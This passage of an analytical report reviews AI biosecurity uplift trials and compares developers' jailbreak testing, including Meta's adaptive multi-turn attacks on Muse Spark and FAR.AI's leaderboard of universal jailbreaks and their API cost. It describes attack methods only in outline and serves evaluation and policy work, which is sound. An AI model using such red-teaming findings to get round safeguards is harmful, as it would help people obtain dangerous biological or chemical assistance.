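The 57 participants formed two cohorts. Ten people from non-scientific fields such as English, film and psychology spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with models or with the internet alone.

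People in the model arm could consult several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through. Everyone recorded a best guess every 30 minutes and stopped when they ran out of time or were no longer making progress.

The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Six were question sets: the Virology Capabilities Test, two similar tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, LAB-Bench, World Class Biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. Participants had 90 minutes to six hours per question. The other two benchmarks were ABC-Bench, with three coding tasks of up to five hours each, and Long-Form Virology, a design exercise of up to 13 hours.

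People with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| DNA fragment design (ABC-Bench) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| DNA-order screening (ABC-Bench) | 5 hours | 0% | 0% | – |
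| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues summarized the overall gain as 4.16-fold, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure compares the odds of a right answer in the two arms. For accuracy p₁ with models and p₀ without:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The matching rise in accuracy is about 3.5-fold, which is still large.

The very low control scores make the ratios look more dramatic. On the virology test, participants had to pick every correct statement and no wrong ones. With five statements, a random guess is right about once in 32 tries, so a score of 5% is close to chance. The model arm also did better when the researchers gave partial credit. But all the question-set results come from the same ten people, so they are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from more people would be.

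Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark where models did not help. The researchers had given both arms the scientific paper containing the key method. They think this left the models less to contribute, because participants had to read the paper rather than find it.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts could use the internet. On virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. This comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30.

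Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The researchers suspect that people sometimes rejected good answers. Novices with models beat the best single model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few participants had found some of the questions online. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ABC-Bench* that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on all three of the benchmark's tasks. Yet none of the novices in the trial scored above zero on the screening task, even with models.

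The safeguards clearly did not stop people from making large gains, but the study by Zhang and colleagues gives no reliable estimate of how often safeguards hindered them. The researchers reported that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They used language models and other software to classify participants' written comments. They suggested that participants describe when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but did not ask directly about safeguards. The reported percentages also fit a total of 77 cases, which is more than the number of people in the study, so some people were probably counted more than once. The software also recorded "LLM refusal" in 22% of control cases, in which nobody was supposed to have a model.

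### Why the laboratory result was different

Active Site found no improvement in its main outcome. Differences between the models explain little of the contrast with the other trial, because participants in both used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Active Site's participants also got GPT-5 in the final weeks and worked with safety classifiers turned off, which should have helped them.

Differences in scoring explain more of the gap between the two trials. Active Site's main outcome required success at three tasks, which hardly anyone managed, while Zhang and colleagues averaged scores across many separate questions. But even on single laboratory tasks, the gains were smaller than in the computer-based trial. The odds ratios for the four tasks after pipetting run from about 0.9 to 1.8, all below 2.63, the lower bound of the interval for the computer-based trial. The laboratory estimates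 are imprecise, so the real gap could be narrower.

The length of a trial may also affect how much uplift it finds. In the computer-based trial, scores in the model arm rose during the session on most benchmarks, while control scores barely changed. Active Site's participants had 156 hours, long enough for people without AI to learn by trial and error. People with models finished cell culture sooner. A lead like that would appear as a difference in success in a short trial, but might not in a long enough one.

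The most obvious explanation is that written tests don't include laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and concluded that AI mainly helps with digital tasks. The DNA assembly results don't fit this explanation well. Choosing the fragments was desk work, yet Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested the right materials about as often as people without them. On ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, by contrast, people with models scored nearly five times as high as the control group. Amazon's trial doesn't fit well either, because the 139 people in its biology part only wrote plans, and Gupta and colleagues still found no material uplift.

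The people designing fragments for ABC-Bench had a well-defined problem and some programming skill. Active Site gave its participants a goal and left them to work out what to ask the models. Those participants had taken only a four-hour course on using models, whereas some participants in the computer-based trial had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. Models may therefore help much more once someone has framed the problem well.

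Researchers could test this by giving novices a written version of each laboratory task before they start the lab work. Half of each arm would get a precise question, and the other half would get only the goal. If the precise question produced most of the uplift, framing the question would be the main obstacle. If participants had workable plans but then failed in the lab, the main obstacle would be physical skill. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately, and they warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies.

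### Novices or trained people

Most of these trials tested novices, although Anthropic has also tested people with doctorates. Gupta and colleagues defend testing people with a little training, on the grounds that someone with none could not act on a model's guidance and an expert could already plan an attack without it. The main question in safety frameworks is whether a model newly enables people who would not otherwise be a credible threat, and a trial with experts would not test that. Gupta and colleagues also claim that including experts would inflate the measured uplift by mixing in skills the experts already had. This argument does not hold for a randomized trial, because experts in the control arm have the same skills and the comparison cancels them out.

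A better reason to focus on novices is that there are so many of them. The number of additional successful attacks a model would cause in any group is roughly:

N × q × Δp

Here N is the size of the group, q is the share of its members who would attempt an attack, and Δp is how much the model raises their chance of success. Suppose one person in a million would try, in a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs. That makes about 300 potential attackers in the general population and 0.2 among the PhDs. The model would have to raise a PhD's chance of success by 1,500 times as much as it raises a novice's for the two groups to add equally to the risk.

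A model may barely change a novice's chance of success but raise an expert's much more. If it raises the novice's chance from zero to one in 100,000 and the expert's from 1% to 5%, the expert's gain is 4,000 times as large. Trained people can ask more precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Past cases also give some reason to worry about them. Scientists with graduate training led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

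Another argument for testing trained people is that it gives an earlier warning if they learn to exploit a model's new ability before novices do. A developer that waits until novices succeed in a trial may already have released several models that helped more capable people.

Existing trials cannot settle the dispute. OpenAI gave its experts and students different versions of GPT-4, and Anthropic gave novices and PhDs different tasks, so neither company's results allow a direct comparison between the two groups. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed how much models helped with cell culture (p = 0.27), but nearly all their participants had very little such experience.

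Both sides pay too little attention to people in between, such as biology graduates without a doctorate. At the 2022 rate, US universities would produce over a million of them in a decade. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can frame questions and judge answers. Amazon's trial excluded such graduates, so it could not test this.

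Researchers could test the two views by recruiting novices, biology graduates and PhDs, then randomly assigning people within each group to work with or without the same model on the same task. A similar Δp across the groups would support the novice argument, while a steep rise with training would support the expert argument. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial with several generations of models to find out whether uplift reaches trained people first.

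Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a difference in uplift between two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average uplift of the same size. A crossover design, in which everyone does one task with the model and a matched task without it, would need fewer people. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.7, 20 people in a crossover trial give about as much precision as 133 people split between two arms. This is especially useful for experts, who are scarce and differ widely in ability. But people who use the model first may remember what it taught them when they do the task without it, so half should start without the model.

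### What makes the results hard to interpret

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. The RAND-led team invited 53 people, and only one of the 16 who agreed worked at an AI company. The practitioners' studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and six of the 16 concerned biology. Two members of the interview team had also worked on the Active Site trial.

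Models can be out of date by the time researchers publish, and repeating a trial on a newer model means recruiting new participants. Companies can also change a model during a study. One practitioner noticed many more refusals from what was supposed to be the same model. If everyone gets an update at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result no longer describes a single model.

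Participants' skill with AI also varies and is improving. One practitioner expected a person who had never used generative AI to gain little, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that studies often conflate what people can do with AI now and what they could do a few years after a model's release. Trials conducted before release measure current ability, but developers need to know what people could do later, especially if they plan to let people download the model.

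Control participants may secretly use AI. If a share c of them get its full benefit, the measured difference is (1 − c) times the true one, so a 10-point gain is measured as 8 points when one in five cheats. The few cases that Active Site's control participants admitted would hide at most about 5% of the effect, far too little to explain the null result. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that participants used models outside the study's platform, but most of those answering the written questions worked in person for an hourly wage with no performance bonus. Such bonuses would better imitate an attacker's motivation but would also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

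The choice of comparison can also hide uplift. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people planned a biological task on paper, to test whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3. The company acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's score was a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. Comparing two models cannot establish that, because both might help a great deal. Comparing each model with its latest rival also brings back the Frontier Model Forum's "shifting goalpost", which one of the practitioners called a "boiling frog" problem.

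The practitioners proposed several remedies:

- Developers could guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model for the whole study.
- Research groups could share standard tasks and agree on what control participants may use.
- Researchers could measure participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance it across the arms and offer training.
- Restricted laptops and blocked websites would make cheating harder, and an "amnesty" afterwards would let people admit to it without penalty.
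- Researchers could disclose sensitive methods to a limited group of reviewers instead of withholding them from everyone.

Most of these suggestions cost little compared with the trial itself, and Active Site already used some of them. Using fixed versions makes a study easier to interpret but doesn't keep it current. Another suggestion is to study a product's effects as a company releases it to different groups in stages. This suits research on productivity much better than research on weapons, where researchers cannot wait to observe the outcome. Paskov and colleagues concluded that no single trial can settle whether a model is safe, and that policymakers should look for agreement among studies with different designs.

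### Uplift as a core safety measure

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that, despite these difficulties, developers should treat harmful uplift as a core measure of safety. They point out that safety benchmark scores often improve as models become more capable in general, and that developers who involve people usually ask them only to judge the model's answers.

Their position paper calls for at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Besides the uplift ratio, this allows researchers to calculate whether the combination beats the better of its two parts:

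S = performance together ÷ the higher of the two separate performances

In the computer-based trial, people with models scored four times as high as the control arm on human pathogens, but only about as high as the average model alone. On molecular biology, they scored about half as high as the best model alone (S of about 0.5). A low S is a warning for developers because uplift could grow without any new release, as people learn to use the model better. A trial that did not also test models alone would miss this.

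The proposal is weaker on how to choose harmless tasks that predict uplift on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. Their example starting point is a minimum correlation of 0.25. At that level, uplift on the harmless task would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one.

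They want developers to publish all three scores with confidence intervals in system cards, government AI safety institutes to register studies securely in advance, and regulators to set levels of uplift that trigger a review. They also want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. If 5% of people succeed unaided, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 77 people per arm, almost exactly as many as in Active Site's trial. Detecting a doubling takes about 715 per arm, more than nine times as many. Developers could therefore realistically run regular trials to find very large effects, but a developer that needs to rule out a doubling would have to share the cost with others or rely on additional kinds of evidence.

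## Meta, xAI and the developers that publish little

Meta and xAI publish long lists of test scores but have not reported a recent uplift trial. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral publish almost nothing about testing for biological uplift or jailbreaks. Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing them, so a missing result does not necessarily mean that a company did no test.

### Meta's 2024 trial and its 2026 replacement

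In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described a trial in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control pairs used only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift. Because anyone could download the model, it is a serious omission that Meta published neither the number of pairs nor their scores. Without them, readers can't work out how large an effect the trial could have missed.

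Meta did not release its 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, for download. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published that April, describes no trial with human participants. Meta first tested the model with question sets and computer-based biology tasks. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the expert baseline. Meta acknowledged that it is hard to tell what score on such a test would mean a model could help someone in the real world.

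To help answer that question, Meta and the consultancy Faculty wrote 44 tasks based on the bottlenecks that would normally stop an attacker. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the available points on average and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%. The table shows how many tasks met at least the 50% threshold.

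| Type of task | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Strongest open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The open-weight model, which Meta did not name and which people can download and run themselves, did about as well as Muse Spark. This suggests that Muse Spark added little to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Meta did not lower Muse Spark's rating on that basis. It decided that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a catastrophic attack, and judged Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards.

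The scores could overstate or understate how much the model would help someone in practice. Muse Spark had no internet access or other tools during these tasks, so the finished product might do better. But the experts often disagreed about which mistakes would ruin a plan, and Meta left these critical failures out of its results, so a "likely enabling" answer might still fail in practice. The open-weight model also graded all the answers, including its own. The 50% and 70% marks are not tied to how often people succeed with such answers.

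### Attacks on Muse Spark's safeguards

Meta therefore justified the release by pointing to its safeguards. It reported that Meta AI, the product built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the harmful prompts in BioTIER, a set of 501 biosecurity requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%, GPT-5.4 about 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 60%. The comparison favours Meta because it tested its own complete product but used the other models through their APIs, without the extra protections in their consumer apps.

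Meta also tried five fixed types of attack on the BioTIER prompts, and Meta AI still refused at least 92.6% of the prompts under each type. For biology, Meta said it planned to investigate adaptive attacks, which change when the model refuses.

In its adaptive tests on other subjects, Meta took 202 prohibited requests from ten areas of harm and put each model through increasingly strong attacks, ending with an AI attacker that revised its approach over several turns. By the end, the attacks had succeeded on 44.6% of the requests with Muse Spark alone and 52.0% with the version of Meta AI that reasons before answering. Meta AI did worse because its built-in instructions made it more willing to help, and Meta had already changed those instructions to bring the figure down from 63%. The test left out continuous monitoring of users, which might catch someone making repeated attempts, but it shows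 that a model that refuses most simple requests can still have weak resistance to a persistent attacker.

Testers from the firm HandshakeAI reported spending about 149 hours attacking the Meta AI product by hand. They made 58 attempts, each a series of revised prompts, and nine succeeded. After Meta improved the system, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, adapting them as they went, and two produced prohibited content. This is clear progress against known weaknesses, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%.

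HandshakeAI's results provide little information about biology. Its testers focused on sexual crimes, violent crimes, non-violent crimes, and self-harm, and could turn to other subjects only after covering those four well enough. Meta did not report a separate result for biological requests.

Scale AI ran the other outside test, using private questions from its FORTRESS benchmark, which measures resistance to extremely harmful requests. Muse Spark received a risk score of 20.3 and the full product 24.0 (lower is better), compared with 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.8 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 29.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta ranked in the middle of the field in the outside results but first in its own biology refusal tests.

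### Muse Spark 1.1

Meta reached the same "high risk" finding for Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant for its chat app, and for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a wider release, in which outside developers could build the model into their own software and connect it to tools. Meta repeated the question sets and the computer-based tasks but reported no new results for the 44 bottleneck tasks and again described no human trial.

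The new model resisted attacks much better. On the 202 prohibited requests, Meta reported an attack success rate of 0.5%, down from 25.2% for the original Muse Spark. Meta's April report had given 44.6% for the original model, so the test or its settings had evidently changed, and figures from the two reports can't be directly compared. Scale AI's benchmark supports the claim of improvement, giving the new model a risk score of 12.3, compared with 16.3 for GPT-5.5 and 18.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 (lower is better). The refusal rate on BioTIER barely changed, at 97.7%.

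Meta gave less attention to novel biological weapons. In April, it had postponed a full assessment of them until a later release called for one, explaining that it had focused on the risks most relevant to a chat app without an API. Version 1.1 had an API, and its average score on a set of biological design tasks rose from 39.2 to 55.2. But in July Meta restated its "high risk" finding only for weapons comparable to existing ones and gave no separate conclusion about novel weapons.

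Meta has promised that its safety reports will cover the shortcomings of its evaluations as well as the results. It largely kept that promise on jailbreaks, since it published unflattering results about its own product. It has not yet explained why it stopped running uplift trials.

### What Meta's bounty pays for

The Future of Life Institute gave two incompatible accounts of Meta's bug bounty in the Summer 2026 edition of its index. It listed bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors" among the company's achievements, but the evidence it gave its reviewers described a programme restricted to privacy and security problems.

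Meta's rules support the second account. Meta invites reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as a way to extract training data. *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) had already described the same scope. Meta's *Payout guidelines* offer up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling" and list rewards for reaching private data or triggering privileged actions, but they list none for obtaining harmful answers. Someone who found a universal biological jailbreak for Muse Spark would have no published basis for claiming a reward. Meta could also be running a private bounty, but the index's evidence does not mention one.

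### xAI's question sets

Elon Musk's xAI, called by its newer name, SpaceXAI, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), has been slower to publish. Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) found no system card a week after the model's July launch. xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, with results on harmful requests and attempts to hijack the model. The lack of a card in July didn't prove that xAI had done no testing, though the August card can't prove that the tests came before the release.

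For Grok 4.1, the model in the index, xAI used question sets on biological knowledge, failed experiments, scientific papers, cloning and chemistry. It did not assign the model a risk level under its own safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning version answered 7% of prohibited requests asked plainly but only 2% of those with a jailbreak added, although an effective jailbreak should raise that figure. The most likely explanation is that the model recognized the jailbreaks, in which case the test showed little beyond resistance to familiar attacks. xAI used the same set of single requests in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the following April.

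xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, released in July 2026, has more detail. It reports that the model scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three times the expert baseline. SecureBio later measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though different settings could account for some of that gap. Grok 4.5 also scored 87.0% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, a type of test on which OpenAI's expert consensus score was 54%.

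Despite these scores, xAI called the model's knowledge "sub-threshold" and inferred that it would offer limited practical uplift to someone already trained. xAI stated no numerical threshold in its biology section and did not compare people's work with and without the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all applied stronger safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and Grok 4.5's scores seem too high to rule it out. xAI's conclusion about trained people also doesn't establish how much the model would help a novice.

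xAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of prohibited requests when attacked with a regularly updated collection of jailbreak methods. The model complied with 1.1% of a broad set of harmful requests in six languages, which the company listed separately from its jailbreak test. The two sets of requests differ, but this is the second card in which attacks appear to work no better than asking directly. With every safeguard on, the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests. xAI did not state how many attacks it tried or how long anyone spent adapting them.

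xAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports refusal rates of 100% for both subjects. An internal test set can no longer detect improvement once a model scores perfectly on it, so outside tests become more useful. The card's biology section lists seven benchmarks and no human trial.

The biology software company LatchBio tested whether Grok 4.6 could recognize dangerous work disguised as ordinary research. xAI reported that its model was the only one to score above 50% both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. Measuring both is fairer than measuring refusal alone, though 50% is a low score for a safeguard. LatchBio also found that almost all the refusals came from the model itself, whereas other developers relied mostly on separate filters. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well xAI's filters would perform if someone persuaded the model to comply. SecureBio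 found the opposite weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose classifiers provided nearly all the protection.

The company runs a public bounty for security flaws, with average payments of up to $20,000 for the most serious ones. Its rules exclude model behaviour and AI safety problems, so jailbreaks do not qualify.

### Missing tests and missing reports

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests in biology for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral's Large 3. It found no details of any such tests for GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, though Z.ai published a cybersecurity score as a measure of ability. The table shows the public record on the six developers as of 3 June 2026.

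| Developer | Human uplift trial | Outside testing before release | Bounty for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Reported for Llama 3, not for Muse Spark | Reported | Outside the published rules |
| xAI | None reported | None specified for Grok 4.1 | Explicitly excluded |
| DeepSeek | None reported | None reported | No public programme found |
| Z.ai | None reported | Company said it commissioned none | No public programme found |
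| Alibaba | None reported | None reported | No public programme found |
| Mistral | None reported | None reported | No public programme found |

Z.ai said it had not had outside testing done, the only direct statement in the table that a company did not do a test. It said this in the index's survey, which DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not return. The disclosure makes Z.ai's record look worse than the records of companies that said nothing, though they may have done no more.

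How much to infer from a company's silence depends on the type of test. A public bounty has to be advertised to work, so a failed search is strong evidence that there isn't one, although a company could still run a private one. Silence about question sets is much weaker evidence, because a company can run one in an afternoon and never mention it. DeepSeek, for example, included some jailbreak tests in its 2025 *Nature* paper on its earlier R1 model, even though the index found none for V4. Uplift trials fall in between. They require recruits, graders and often contractors, which makes them harder to keep quiet, and a company with a reassuring result would want to cite it. I think it is more likely than not that none of the four has run one, but a company with an alarming result would have a reason to keep it private.

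The index grades nine companies and omits Amazon, which has published more work with human participants than most of them. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon combined automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift studies before judging the model safe to release. Amazon later carried out the much larger trial described by Gupta and colleagues.

### Rules that shape disclosure

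Under China's rules, companies' safety information goes mainly to the state. The binding rules that the Future of Life Institute summarized require companies to limit the personal data they collect and label AI-generated content. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

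The technical requirements for that process call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%. Most of the risks they list concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. The 2024 version lists biological weapons as a long-term concern but sets no specific test for them. Companies give their results to regulators and do not have to publish them. A Chinese developer may therefore hold refusal data that outsiders never see, but the requirements do not oblige it to run an uplift trial or pay people to look for biological jailbreaks.

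Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which names human uplift studies as one acceptable method of evaluation. For the most capable models, the code requires developers to send a detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Developers therefore publish different amounts partly because the laws differ, although no law prevented Mistral or the Chinese companies from publishing more.

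### What outsiders measured

Outsiders can download many Chinese models and test them without the developers' help. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the most resistant of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The requests were not specifically about biology, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, but the gap is too large for small differences in method to explain.

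Meta's tests for the April Muse Spark report found similar results on biology. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 13.3% of the harmful BioTIER prompts, even though no jailbreak was used. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 21.2%. Both refused more of the chemical weapons prompts, 66.1% and 86.6% respectively. Neither refused any of a subset of virology questions that SecureBio had marked for refusal, but GPT-5.4 refused only 8.6% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2.2%. Developers evidently disagree about which virology questions are dangerous to answer, so a low refusal rate on this subset does not by itself show that a safeguard failed.

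Low refusal rates matter more in models with extensive virology knowledge. In Meta's testing, Kimi K2.5 scored 41.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about eight points below Muse Spark and nearly twice the expert baseline. Results for DeepSeek-R1, a much older model, can't show how V4 behaves. Users can remove the refusal training from either company's downloadable models and avoid any filter, so the safety of a release depends mostly on how much the model helps people without those safeguards. Neither company has published a trial that measures this.

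## Outside tests that compare jailbreak resistance across developers

Meta's product ranked first in the company's own test of biology refusals but in the middle in Scale AI's outside test. Several organizations have therefore begun attacking different developers' models with the same methods. FAR.AI, a research organization that had earlier tested ChatGPT agent, measured jailbreak resistance in dollars. The UK AI Security Institute timed its experts' attacks, and others counted how often attacks succeeded.

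### Why developers' own figures can't be ranked

The developers' own figures aren't directly comparable because each company counted different kinds of successes and attempts, so OpenAI's much higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it is far behind its rivals. About 9% of red-teamers' submissions against ChatGPT agent (16 of 179) exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, but those red-teamers had relevant PhDs and probably submitted their most promising work. xAI used a collection of existing jailbreak methods and reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of prohibited requests under attack. Anthropic's red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but Anthropic counted every attempt, not only the promising ones.

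The form of the attack can change how models rank. Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 models in *proprietary problems* and found success rates from about 2% to 65% when the attacker sent a single message, and from 8% to 88% when the attacker could send several. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar single-message rates, at 2.2% and 2.7%, but their multi-message rates were 11.2% and 24.7%. Three Amazon models did better against multi-message attacks than against single messages. Settings also matter. The multi-message success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

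Products also change after release, while a system card describes only the version its developer tested. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so the nonprofit now reruns its biology refusal test regularly. Most models' scores were steady between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

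*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards. It recommends that developers use shared benchmarks, report how often they block harmless requests, and give separate results for each major way they offer a model.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard avoids many of these problems by using the same attacks, questions and grader for every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the first round, in which FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the developers' APIs between late June and mid-July 2026.

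The team wrote 72 prohibited requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. It then built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques, most of them public. Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack succeeded on at least half, the team tried it on 24 requests, and if it passed again, on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

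| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-designed attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the average amount FAR.AI spent on the API for each universal jailbreak it found. It excludes wages and the work of building the attack software, and it depends on the developer's API prices. The figures imply that the whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, so part of the gap between $58 and $278 comes from the cost of running the tests. The number of universal jailbreaks found is a better guide to the difference between the two models.

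According to the technical report, $58 buys a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain, and most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one. This contradicts FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the $58 attack as one that worked in every domain.

The random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, so its results can't be used to rank them on biology. Expert-designed attacks also produced none for Grok 4.5, although they had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The wide gap in the headline figures comes from the other four domains.

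The biology result may also be too favourable, because the automated grader often failed to recognize successful attacks. FAR.AI's staff checked a sample of answers by hand and found 60 biology answers that were real jailbreaks, 20 of which the grader had missed. If it missed a third of the successes for every attack, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% mark. The miss rate must vary, since the same grader recognized the ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but an attack that narrowly deserved to pass could easily have failed. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. That is reasonable for the overall ranking, but it doesn't correct for the jailbreaks missed in biology.

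The ranking may already be out of date for xAI and Google, which have both released newer models since July. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, another security vendor, rank Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models.

### What the $14,000 estimate means

Because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no average to calculate and estimated a lower limit instead. After 1,000 failures, up to three attacks in every 1,000 might still be universal, and someone trying them in random order would need about 333 on average to find one. With n failed attacks, the limit on the average cost is:

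average cost ≥ (n ÷ 3) × requests per attack × price per request

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the average amount an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, but a lucky attacker could spend much less. If three attacks in 1,000 were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

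The figure also depends on how many requests the attacker uses on attacks that fail. The researchers assume a careful attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops those that do badly, and runs the full 103-request test on the rest. Yet they list the same $14,200 for an attacker who runs the full test every time. If almost every attack failed the first check, their formula would put the careful attacker's limit at about $1,100, a thirteenth of the listed figure. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank above the other two models, but the "over a hundredfold" difference in cost would be much smaller.

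The estimate applies only to attacks like those FAR.AI tried, which were fixed in advance and did not adapt when a model refused. Adaptive attacks can work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's head, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

GPT-5.5 is an example of what such a test can miss. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, but the UK institute had earlier broken its cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Even at $500 an hour, though, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, far less than $14,000.

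FAR.AI therefore presents its standard as a minimum. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already know how to stop, and one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks other than these 1,500.

### Expert time and the UK institute

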